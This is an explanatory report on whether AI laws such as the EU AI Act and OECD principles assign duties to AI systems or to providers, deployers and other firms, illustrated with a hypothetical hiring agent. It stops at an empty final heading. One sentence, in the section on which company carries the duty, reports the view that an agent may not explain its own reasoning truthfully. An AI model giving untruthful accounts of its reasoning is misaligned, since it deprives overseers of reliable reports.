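# Whether AI Regulations Assign Duties to AI Systems or to the Organisations Behind Them

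## What does it mean for a law to regulate an AI system rather than a company?

AI regulation is the set of binding rules that governments use to control how people and organisations develop, sell and use artificial intelligence. Many of these rules set requirements for the technology itself, such as that a system must be accurate or a model must pass certain tests. But a court cannot fine software, and a regulator cannot order it to attend a hearing, so a person or organisation has to be responsible for meeting each requirement. Laws differ in how they identify that person or organisation, and in which facts make the rule apply. These differences matter more now that companies use AI agents, because several companies are usually involved in making and running a single agent. AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and act through other software with limited human involvement.

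A law on lifts could say "a lift must have a brake" or "the manufacturer must fit a brake". Under either wording, an inspector who finds a lift without a brake goes to the manufacturer, and the lift itself has no duties. The wording still matters, because only the second version identifies who must act. With the first, the law needs another provision making someone responsible for a missing brake. If the drafters forget that provision or write it too narrowly, the requirement stands but nobody has to meet it.

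AI laws often make the AI system the grammatical subject of a requirement. Under Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, certain AI systems must "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that a different article makes the company providing the system responsible for meeting that requirement.

### Four questions to ask of any rule

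*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) distinguishes what a regulation covers, whom it covers, where it applies and when it applies. The last two depend on the country. With AI, most of the difficulty is in the first two, which are easier to keep apart if the reader also asks which fact triggers the rule and what an authority can do about a breach.

SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that was vetoed in September 2024, is a convenient first exercise. The answers here follow the summary of the bill in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025).

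1. *What thing does the rule define?* An AI model. This is the artifact, the technical thing of which the rule speaks.
2. *What triggers it?* Training the model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A later amendment added a second condition, that this computing work cost at least $100 million.
3. *Who is the duty-bearer?* The developer, which would have had to submit a safety plan and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million.
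4. *Whom or what does a remedy act on?* The developer again. The state's attorney general could have sued it for money.

Ball and Ramakrishnan classify SB 1047 as model-based regulation. The label fits the first two answers, but the other two name a company.

A law's definition of AI determines which systems it covers, while its trigger determines when obligations apply. Schuett found that existing definitions of AI are far too broad, covering even game-playing programs that don't need regulation. He proposed dropping the word "AI" from the scope of a law and naming the techniques, applications and capabilities that cause the risk. EU legislators kept the broad definition but added a narrower trigger, so most of the AI Act's substantive obligations apply only if an AI system also counts as "high-risk".

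An authority can direct a remedy at an AI system as well as at the company behind it. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines two such remedies, recall and withdrawal. A recall means returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. A withdrawal stops a system that is still in the supply chain from being offered on the market. Both remedies affect the system, but an official usually brings them about by requiring a provider to act.

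### Models, systems, agents and persons

People use "model" and "system" loosely, but laws attach different duties to each. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, propose a working boundary for today's neural networks. They define a model as the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture needed to run them. A system is one or more models, plus an interface for inputs and outputs and the configuration that ties the parts together. A company's standing instructions for its chatbot therefore belong to the system, as does a database the chatbot consults. The proposal, which has no legal force, follows a review of more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. These contained few definitions of "AI model", and those were often just derived from definitions of "AI system".

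Where the boundary between an AI system and its underlying model falls can determine who is to blame. Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model because components added at the system level had led the model to produce the obscene output. The boundary can also weaken a remedy. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT from operating in the country over how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data to train the underlying model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues observe that the authority had acted on the service, while the data may already have been embedded in the model.

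EU law defines an "AI system" without mentioning any person. The term covers any machine-based system that is built to work with some degree of autonomy and that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Those outputs may be predictions, text or decisions, as long as they can affect something outside the system.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act has no legal category for agents, but argues that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. Agents differ from other AI systems in that they plan, call outside tools, carry out intermediate steps without approval for each one, and change things in the world, for example by sending an email or making a payment. In its guidance page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission takes much the same view. It expects an agent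 typically to contain a general-purpose AI model, the Act's term for a model that can do many distinct tasks and be built into many systems. Since an agent usually also has an interface, it counts as a system too. So when one firm builds an agent on another firm's model, the law covers both the model and the system, and a different company may be responsible for each.

A "legal person" is an organisation, such as a company, that can hold rights and duties in its own name and can sue or be sued. A human being is a "natural person". The EU AI Act defines its roles in terms of these persons and other bodies, so software cannot fill any of them. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal,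 non-professional purposes. The term "operator" covers providers, deployers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives.

Some scholarship uses the Act's terms differently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the Act's deployer the "user" and keeps "deployer" for an intermediary firm that adapts a model to a particular job. When moving between statutes and scholarship, it helps to check which sense an author intends.

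### Product, firm or use

Regulation in older fields can start from either the product or the firm. Drug regulation starts from the product, so each medicine has to meet its own requirements, whichever company makes it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this suits drugs because the process of developing them changes little from year to year and because, in most circumstances, nothing the maker does after a pill leaves the factory can make it more dangerous. A bank, however, provides its services continuously, and a lapse in its internal processes can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. Many financial rules therefore start from the firm, and their requirements vary with characteristics such as its size.

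In both fields, companies must comply and are penalised if they don't, but the rules are triggered by different things. This difference is less clear-cut than the comparison suggests, because financial law also has product rules, such as consumer protection rules for particular kinds of financial product. Ball and Ramakrishnan were arguing for firm-based rules on the most advanced AI, so they had some reason to draw the contrast sharply.

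An AI rule that works like drug regulation is *artifact-centred*, meaning that whether it applies depends on properties of a model or system. SB 1047 was an example because it set a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An AI rule that works like bank regulation is *actor-centred* and depends on the size, role or conduct of an organisation. Ball and Ramakrishnan drafted a sample rule that would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, so it could apply to a company that has never released a model.

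Other rules are *use-based*, meaning that they apply according to the task an AI system performs, regardless of the model's properties or the developer's size. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have applied to AI systems making decisions with a "material impact" on a person's access to jobs, banking, insurance and similar services. Developers, distributors and business users other than small businesses would have had to write risk management plans and impact assessments. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that so broad a notion of "decision" might cover an employer who merely advertises a job on social media, because an algorithm selects who sees the advertisement. They concede that a court might have rejected this reading as absurd, but the example shows that the scope of a use-based rule depends on how narrowly it describes the use.

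Real laws mix these kinds of regulation. A legislature could impose company-wide duties, from staff vetting to the protection of trade secrets, on any developer that has trained even one model above 10²⁶ operations. A model's training compute would then trigger duties for the whole firm. The EU AI Act mixes different criteria. It relies largely on training compute for the most capable models, but for hiring software it relies on the intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies for the system. Gardhouse and colleagues nevertheless call the Act as a whole "artifact-centric", because in both cases it treats risk as a property of a bounded technical object that a provider can assess beforehand. They object that an agent's risks also depend on the tools and permissions it receives later.

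### Four companies and a hiring agent

Suppose company A trains a general-purpose model, and company B builds a hiring agent on it. The agent screens applications, ranks candidates, books interviews and drafts rejection emails, the tasks that Nannini and colleagues list for recruitment agents. Employer C uses the agent. Company D supplies an outside tool that the agent calls to check whether candidates hold the degrees they claim. The four form a value chain, the series of organisations that make, supply, combine and use the parts of an AI system.

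Under the Act, A is the provider of a model, B is the provider of a system and C is a deployer. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the demanding rules will apply to B's agent, but not yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems used in employment, among other fields. Gardhouse and colleagues give the new start dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. D has no obvious place in the scheme, because Gardhouse and colleagues observe that firms that make tools for agents are providers of neither a model nor a system. They add that the Act leaves these firms to be governed mostly by their contracts with other companies.

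Suppose D's service returns the wrong record, so the agent rejects a qualified candidate. Reed and colleagues explain why it is hard to find one company that could have prevented this. The model's developer understands its limitations and known failure modes but does not know how others will use it. The firm that adapts the model is often smaller and less technically capable, yet it shapes the product for the setting in which the harm occurs. The employer understands its own hiring best but may not know about defects discovered further up the supply chain. Some risks arise only from how the parts interact, and nobody can see them until the agent is in use.

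### What is actually in dispute

Current laws place their duties on persons and organisations, not on AI agents. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator, likewise tells businesses in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the EU AI Act's obligations apply to providers and deployers. Regulating "the system rather than the company" therefore affects what triggers a duty and how the law describes the requirement, but a company has to comply either way.

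People still disagree about what should bring a company under a rule. Legislators can base this on how much computing went into the company's model, how much the company spends on research, or whether others use the model for a purpose such as choosing between job applicants. Each choice covers different companies and misses different risks.

Another question is which company in the chain should carry the duty. Traditionally it would be C, since organisations have always answered for what their staff do, and an agent could be treated as a member of staff. Reed and colleagues think the analogy is weak because an agent is less predictable than an employee and may not explain its own reasoning truthfully. They add that even for human agents and ordinary machines, legal responsibility depends on what the responsible party could foresee and what precautions it took. They would still place the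 main duty on the organisation using the AI, and give the others a share according to their contribution, knowledge and control. There is also a danger of leaving too much to users. Gardhouse and colleagues note that software providers in the United States have in some settings pushed risk management onto end users who lacked the practical means to do it.

The hardest cases are those in which nobody fits the legal description. D is a mild case, because D at least exists and has contracts. If an agent was set up to act on its own behalf, or is still running after the person it worked for has died, there may be no one to order, fine or sue. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out a scheme that attaches every obligation to a legal person and would refuse to register such an agent. The paper leaves open whether the law should ever recognise one as a legal person.

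## How does the EU AI Act turn requirements for systems into duties for companies?

The EU AI Act has one set of duties for high-risk AI systems, such as B's hiring agent, and another for general-purpose AI models, such as the one A trained. In both cases the Act describes a kind of technology and then, often in a different article, makes a company responsible for it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 and rewrote some of these articles.

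### From the system to its provider

Articles 8 to 15 set out the requirements for high-risk AI systems, and their wording is mostly about things rather than companies. The text used here is Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the changes marked. Under Article 8, high-risk systems "shall comply with the requirements laid down in this Section". Article 9 requires a risk management system, a documented process for finding and reducing risks throughout the product's life, but its opening rule does not say who must set one up. Article 10 requires relevant and sufficiently representative data for training and testing. The other articles cover technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

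Under Article 16(a), providers must "ensure that their high-risk AI systems are compliant" with those requirements, according to the consolidated Act as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. If the data behind the hiring agent under-represent older applicants, B is therefore the company in breach. Article 16(b) requires B to put its name on the agent or its documentation, which helps inspectors find the company. Under the rest of Article 16, B must run a quality management system, carry out a conformity assessment (a check that the product meets Articles 8 to 15), sign a declaration of conformity, register the agent in an EU database and correct it if it does not comply. B can do the conformity assessment itself, because hiring is one of the uses listed in Annex III and only biometric systems on that list can currently need an outside assessor.

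Article 9 requires that the risk remaining after all precautions "is judged to be acceptable", but its impersonal drafting leaves open who judges. Because Article 16(a) makes B responsible for compliance, B has to make the judgement first. A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, can dispute it later. Article 9 also limits B's risk management to risks that B can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, which excludes any risk that only the employer could prevent.

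Elsewhere the Act names both the company and the system in one sentence. Under Article 50(1), which has applied since 2 August 2026, providers must ensure that systems meant to interact directly with people are designed so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. B's agent writes to candidates, so B already has this duty. The drafters could have written Articles 8 to 15 this way with the same legal result. Instead they followed EU product safety law, which commonly sets requirements for a product and then lists the duties of its manufacturer, importer and distributor.

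An employer can be a provider too. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so if C had built an agent in-house to screen its applicants, C would be both provider and deployer. The same would apply if C had paid a contractor to build the agent and then run it under C's name, because the definition of a provider includes anyone who has a system developed.

B has these duties whatever its size, but its size affects how it may perform them. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized enterprises, and the somewhat larger firms it calls small mid-caps, submit technical documentation in a simplified form. Every provider may adapt its quality management system to the size of its organisation, as long as this does not lower the level of protection.

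### The employer's own duties

C has separate duties under Article 26, even if B has met all of its own. It must use the agent according to B's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If C controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the agent and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If C has reason to think the agent presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform B and the authority.

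C must tell candidates that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them. If it also used the agent to rank staff for promotion, it would first have to inform them and their representatives. A rejected candidate may be able to ask for an explanation, since Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists a right to explanations of individual decisions based on Annex III systems.

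C's duties depend partly on the instructions B writes. Suppose B instructs employers to have a person check every rejection based on a missing degree. If C skips the check and D's service has returned the wrong record, C has broken Article 26. If B's instructions don't mention the check, C still needs competent people overseeing the agent, but it is much harder to show that they should have made that particular check. The question then is whether B's instructions and its design for human oversight were good enough.

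One deployer duty depends on the kind of organisation using the system. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. These deployers are public bodies, private firms providing public services, and anyone using AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that bought B's agent would have to do this assessment, but a private retailer using it for the same jobs would not.

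### When the provider is outside the EU

The Act applies to B wherever B is based, if B sells the agent in the EU or the agent's output is used there. An EU authority may struggle to enforce a duty against a company with no office in Europe, so the Act gives other companies supporting duties.

An *authorised representative* is a person or organisation in the EU that accepts a written mandate to carry out certain obligations for the provider. Article 22 requires a non-EU provider of a high-risk system to appoint one. The representative must keep the provider's documents available for ten years and answer the authorities' requests. It must end the mandate if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act. An *importer* is based in the EU and places on the market a system bearing a non-EU company's name. It must first check that the provider has completed the conformity assessment,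 drawn up the documentation and appointed a representative. A *distributor* is any other company in the supply chain that makes the system available in the EU. It must check for the CE marking (the provider's visible claim that the product conforms), the declaration of conformity and the instructions.

These companies mainly check another firm's paperwork, and none of them has to make the agent accurate. There may also be no importer or distributor if, for example, B is in Canada and sells access directly to C over the internet. The authorised representative would then be the only company in the EU acting for B.

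### How a system becomes high-risk

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Software in a surgical robot is a typical case. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, law enforcement and employment. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example.

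Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because its provider intends it only for a narrow procedural task or to prepare for a human assessment. A tool that only puts CVs into a common format might qualify for this exemption. B's agent almost certainly would not, because it ranks candidates. Ranking them is a form of profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate people, and a system that profiles people is never exempt. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system, although the Omnibus shortened the registration form.

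Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines by the provider's own instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A system can be high-risk before anyone has used it for a listed purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines on classification. The Act therefore treats a use listed in Annex III as a property that the product already has when it goes on sale. The firm adds that, under the guidelines, complex and agentic systems are assessed as a whole, which would make it difficult for B to avoid classification by presenting its agent as several small tools.

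This works well enough for a product sold to recruiters, but it applies less clearly to a general assistant whose provider invites customers to use it for almost anything. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, are strict about such systems. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose will include them, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote that use. The provider makes this assessment itself, supervised by the authorities.

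DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, reads the paragraph as effectively creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. It warns that this may set a high bar, since many providers openly advertise their general-purpose products for recruitment and other human resources work.

The Commission has a good textual basis for looking past the terms of service, because the definition of intended purpose expressly includes promotional material. Its use of foreseeability is easier to challenge. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for foreseeable uses outside the intended purpose. The Omnibus also separates the two ideas in its new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. A provider breaks that ban if such images are the system's intended purpose, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the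 system lacks reasonable safeguards. If an intended purpose already included foreseeable uses, the legislators would have had less need for the second ground. However, a purely literal reading would let a company sell a tool for every office task and avoid responsibility for the risky ones by not mentioning them.

The European Commission's guidelines would not settle the point even in final form, because they are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for issuing them. Its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gave 23 July as the end of the consultation and still described them as a draft in September.

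### When another company becomes the provider

Article 25 moves the provider's duties to a different company when that company changes what the product is or whose name it carries. The European Commission's *Article 25* page and the draft guidelines give three situations, any one of which is enough:

- The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. C would become a provider by offering B's agent to other employers as "C Recruit", although C and B may agree by contract to divide the obligations differently.
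- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk. The change must be one that the original conformity assessment did not foresee, and it must either affect compliance or alter the intended purpose. C might do this by retraining the agent's ranking component on its own past hiring decisions.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

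The last situation matters most for general-purpose products. Suppose A also sells an office assistant built on its model, and C uses that assistant, without B's agent, to rank job applicants. If A advertised the assistant for human resources work, it was probably high-risk from the start, with A as its provider and C as an ordinary deployer. But if A consistently excluded hiring from its documents and advertising, C has given the assistant a new purpose and becomes its provider. The software and its use are the same in both cases, so which company has to satisfy Articles 8 to 15 depends on how A described the product.

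An employer that becomes a provider in this way knows little about how the system was made. Article 25(2) tries to deal with this. Once the role has moved, the original company is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must cooperate with its successor. The Omnibus made this duty more concrete. Where relevant, the original provider has to hand over:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with Article 16;
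- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The original provider, however, owes none of this if it has made clear that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A can therefore forbid high-risk adaptation. If C goes ahead anyway, C takes on the full duties of a provider but has no right under this paragraph of the Act to the information needed to perform them. The exception is defensible because A should not have to support a use it has ruled out, and it may also discourage C from trying. But it could leave the rejected applicants with a company that is responsible for the system's accuracy and unable to examine how the system works.

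The strict approach in the draft guidelines would narrow the exception. If A's advertising promotes hiring while its terms forbid it, the assistant is already high-risk and A is still its provider, so there is no transfer to which the exception could apply. The exception is also of little use to B, because B's agent is high-risk from the outset and nobody can turn it into a high-risk system later.

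Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the regulation think tank CERRE, notes that real value chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's fixed roles, and that Article 25(4) extends cooperation to suppliers of tools, services and components. D has no role of its own under the Act, but it is one of these suppliers and needs a written agreement with B if the agent uses its degree-checking service.

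The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of things supplied, which brings in A as well. According to MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, parliamentary officials provisionally agreed in April 2026 to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. The final text does both, adding breaches of Article 25(2) and 25(4) to the infringements that can lead to a fine. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components, other than general-purpose models, are exempt from the written agreement.

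C may also be able to use Article 25(4) to get around A's refusal to help. C could argue that A supplies an AI system used in C's new high-risk product and so must agree terms with C. A would reply that it never agreed to supply anything for that product. The text does not settle this. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### The track for general-purpose models

Articles 51 to 55 set separate rules for A's model. These rules apply because the model is general-purpose and don't require an intended purpose, so A has the same duties whether B uses the model to rank applicants or to write recipes.

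Article 53 gives every provider of such a model four basic duties. A must:

1. keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request;
2. give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations;
3. have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
4. publish a summary of the content used for training.

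Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model presents a systemic risk. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU also needs an authorised representative, with a similar exemption for open-source models.

B relies on the second duty. If A's model is worse at understanding CVs written in Polish, for instance, A's documentation should help B discover this, but Article 53 does not require A to make the model good at reading them. B has to make the finished agent accurate enough for hiring, or choose a different model.

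Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with *systemic risk*. This is a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and is large enough to significantly affect the EU market, through either the model's reach or harm to things such as public health or security. Providers must test these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

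A model can enter this category in the following ways.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will, so the duty can arise before training has finished. The provider can argue that its model presents no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps the classification.

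The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what it should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark performance and number of users. Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. After six months, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

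Companies can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing the Code gives a company less protection than following a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the Code carries no such presumption and that the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve the Code formally through an implementing act, on the ground that codes of practice have only limited legal effect. The Commission must still assess whether the Code is adequate and publish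 the result. Companies that do not sign can show by other means that they comply.

Commitment 8 of the Code's safety chapter deals with who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this commitment. Companies must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must give those responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must promote a healthy risk culture. The report considers the allocation of responsibilities the part most in need of clarification and provides a checklist for it. A fact about one model, such as the amount of computation used to train it, can therefore lead to commitments about how the whole company is managed.

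### When the duties start

The Act's rules for models and for high-risk systems both start from facts about the model or system, and a company has to comply with them. Only the model rules apply so far.

| What the rules concern | What brings it within them | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk system under Annex III | The provider intends it for a listed use, such as recruitment | Provider and deployer, plus any importer, distributor or authorised representative | 2 December 2027 |
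| High-risk system under Annex I | It is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs third-party assessment | The same companies | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose AI model | It can do a wide range of tasks and is on the EU market | Provider of the model | 2 August 2025 |
| General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Provider of the model | 2 August 2025 |

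According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, Article 101, on fines for model providers, was excluded from the 2025 start date and took effect a year later. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Missing standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The European Parliament briefing records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. It covers how B manages quality as a company, but the standards for testing the hiring agent itself were still in development.

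For products already on sale, the delay could last much longer. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that reaches the market before the Act's high-risk rules start to apply to it comes under those rules only if its design later changes significantly. The relevant date is when the first unit of a type and model reached the market, so later sales to new customers do not affect the exemption. If B launches its agent in mid-2027 and leaves the design unchanged, B could keep selling it to private employers without meeting Articles 8 to 15, and those employers would not have to follow Article 26. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

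Hiring agents will probably change before long, because companies such as A regularly replace their models. It is less clear which updates would end the exemption. A recital in the original Act equates a significant design change with a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment. But an agent sold under the exemption may never have had such an assessment to compare the change with.

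## Whom do the OECD's texts address?

The EU took most of its definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries. The definition appears in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, which the organisation revised in 2023 and 2024. Unlike the AI Act, the Recommendation is not legally binding, and it describes the people behind AI much more loosely.

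### A system and its actors

The Recommendation defines both "AI system" and "AI actors". An AI actor is any person or organisation with "an active role" in a system's lifecycle, expressly including those that deploy or operate AI. The lifecycle runs from planning and data collection through model building, testing and release to operation, monitoring and retirement. A wider term, "stakeholders", also covers everyone whom a system affects. An applicant whom B's agent rejects is therefore a stakeholder but not an actor.

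Some of the five principles that follow are about systems and others about people. Under Principle 1.4, AI systems "should be robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle", and there should be mechanisms for overriding or shutting down a system that risks causing undue harm. Principle 1.4 doesn't specify who should provide these mechanisms, but Principle 1.5 makes AI actors accountable for "the proper functioning of AI systems" and for respecting the other principles, based on their roles and the context.

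Similarly, Article 15 of the AI Act requires a system to be accurate, and Article 16(a) makes the provider responsible. But Principle 1.5 covers every actor, not just one company, and leaves them to work out how to divide the responsibility. If the hiring agent ranks older applicants too low, A and B are both accountable, and the Recommendation doesn't specify which of them should have found the fault.

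The OECD's 2024 revision made Principle 1.5 more specific by moving the text on traceability and risk management into it. Actors should now manage risks in every phase of the lifecycle according to their roles, the context and "their ability to act", and cooperate, where appropriate, with suppliers and users. Ability to act is a sensible criterion, since A can retrain the model and C cannot, but someone still has to apply it case by case.

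The Recommendation addresses companies as well as governments, although governments, not companies, adhere to it. It separately "calls on all AI actors" to implement the principles, and three of the five principles name those actors as the ones who should act. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the Recommendation as applying mainly to government in its entry *OECD AI Principles (May 2024 update)*. That classification fits the formal commitment and the Recommendation's second half, which is entirely about public policy, such as research funding and preparing workers for change.

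### How legislators borrowed the definition

In November 2023 the OECD replaced "human-defined objectives" in its 2019 definition with "explicit or implicit objectives", which allows for goals that nobody wrote down. It also added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the definition covers generative AI, and recognised that input can come from machines as well as humans and that some systems keep changing after deployment.

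The timing suited the EU, whose legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the OECD expected the new wording to go into the Act. The OECD followed with an explanatory memorandum in March 2024. In its notice of the memorandum, the OECD (2024) wrote that the definition was meant to establish what counts as an AI system "for purposes of the recommendation".

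That modest purpose helps explain why the definition is so broad. According to the OECD, the definition typically covers knowledge-based software as well as machine learning. Such breadth does little harm in a document that carries no penalties, but in a statute it can put duties on the makers of harmless programs, as Schuett objected.

The EU and OECD definitions are nearly identical, except in how they treat autonomy and adaptiveness. The OECD notes in a separate closing sentence that AI systems vary in both. The EU moved them into the main definition, so a system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness". Adaptiveness is therefore optional, but autonomy seems to be required, so a company could argue that its software has none and falls outside the definition. Neither definition mentions a maker or user.

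*Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026) lists four frameworks that adopt the OECD's definition, refer to it or depart from it only slightly: the AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention, a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The OECD is reporting its own influence, and the last two frameworks are voluntary, so the list is better evidence of a shared vocabulary than of wide adoption in law.

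EU legislators wrote a closed list of roles instead of copying the OECD's definition of AI actors, and they changed the meaning of "deploy". The OECD explains that deploying a system, in the Recommendation, means making it available for use, as B does, whereas the AI Act's deployer is the organisation using the system, which is C.

In the AI Act, lawmakers adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system more readily than its definition of AI actors. NIST's framework quotes the definition of AI actors as well. NIST could use this broad definition because its framework is voluntary, so nobody can be fined for ignoring it. A regulator has to know which company to pursue, and "those who play an active role" could include a freelance tester. The EU kept the OECD's idea that responsibility depends on role, but had to define the roles.

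### Where agents fit

The OECD has not added a definition of agents to the Recommendation. Its working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) instead compares existing definitions of agents with the elements of the OECD's definition of an AI system. According to PPC Land's trade-press account, *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, all 18 sources in the comparison mention objectives and outputs, and the outputs are typically actions. Most also mention autonomy, but only four mention data or input.

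The paper separates "AI agents" from "agentic AI". *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a summary on the OECD's website, describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and pursue complex objectives over longer periods, in less predictable surroundings and with little supervision. By these definitions, B's product is an AI agent. It would become agentic AI if B rebuilt it as several coordinated agents that shared the screening, ranking and interview booking. In either case, the product would be an AI system, and A and B would be AI actors.

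The paper also describes four levels of autonomy in taking action, which PPC Land sets out. Applied to rejection emails, they look like this:

| Level | What happens to a rejection email |
|---|---|
| No action | The agent recommends a rejection, and a recruiter decides whether to act on it |
| Low | The agent proposes an email and sends it only if a recruiter approves |
| Medium | The agent sends the email unless a recruiter stops it |
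| High | The agent sends the email with no human involved |

If B lets customers choose between these settings, one employer's copy of the agent could be at the lowest level and another's at the highest. A legislature that used autonomy as a trigger would have to decide whether B's design or C's settings counted. The OECD paper does not address that question. It suggests that later work could classify agents by autonomy, adaptiveness, field of use and scale of impact, and PPC Land notes that accountability is also left for further study.

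The vocabulary is still unsettled. Darous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, written for the innovation lab of France's data protection authority, points to the roughly ten definitions in the OECD paper as evidence that none is universally accepted. *Mind the Gap* (2026) finds technical mistakes in each of the main official definitions it surveys and proposes its own, based on the documentation of six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Cloud. The dispute has little effect on who is responsible as long as the rules apply to all AI systems, but it would matter a good deal if a law created duties only for "agentic AI".

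### What the guidance asks of companies

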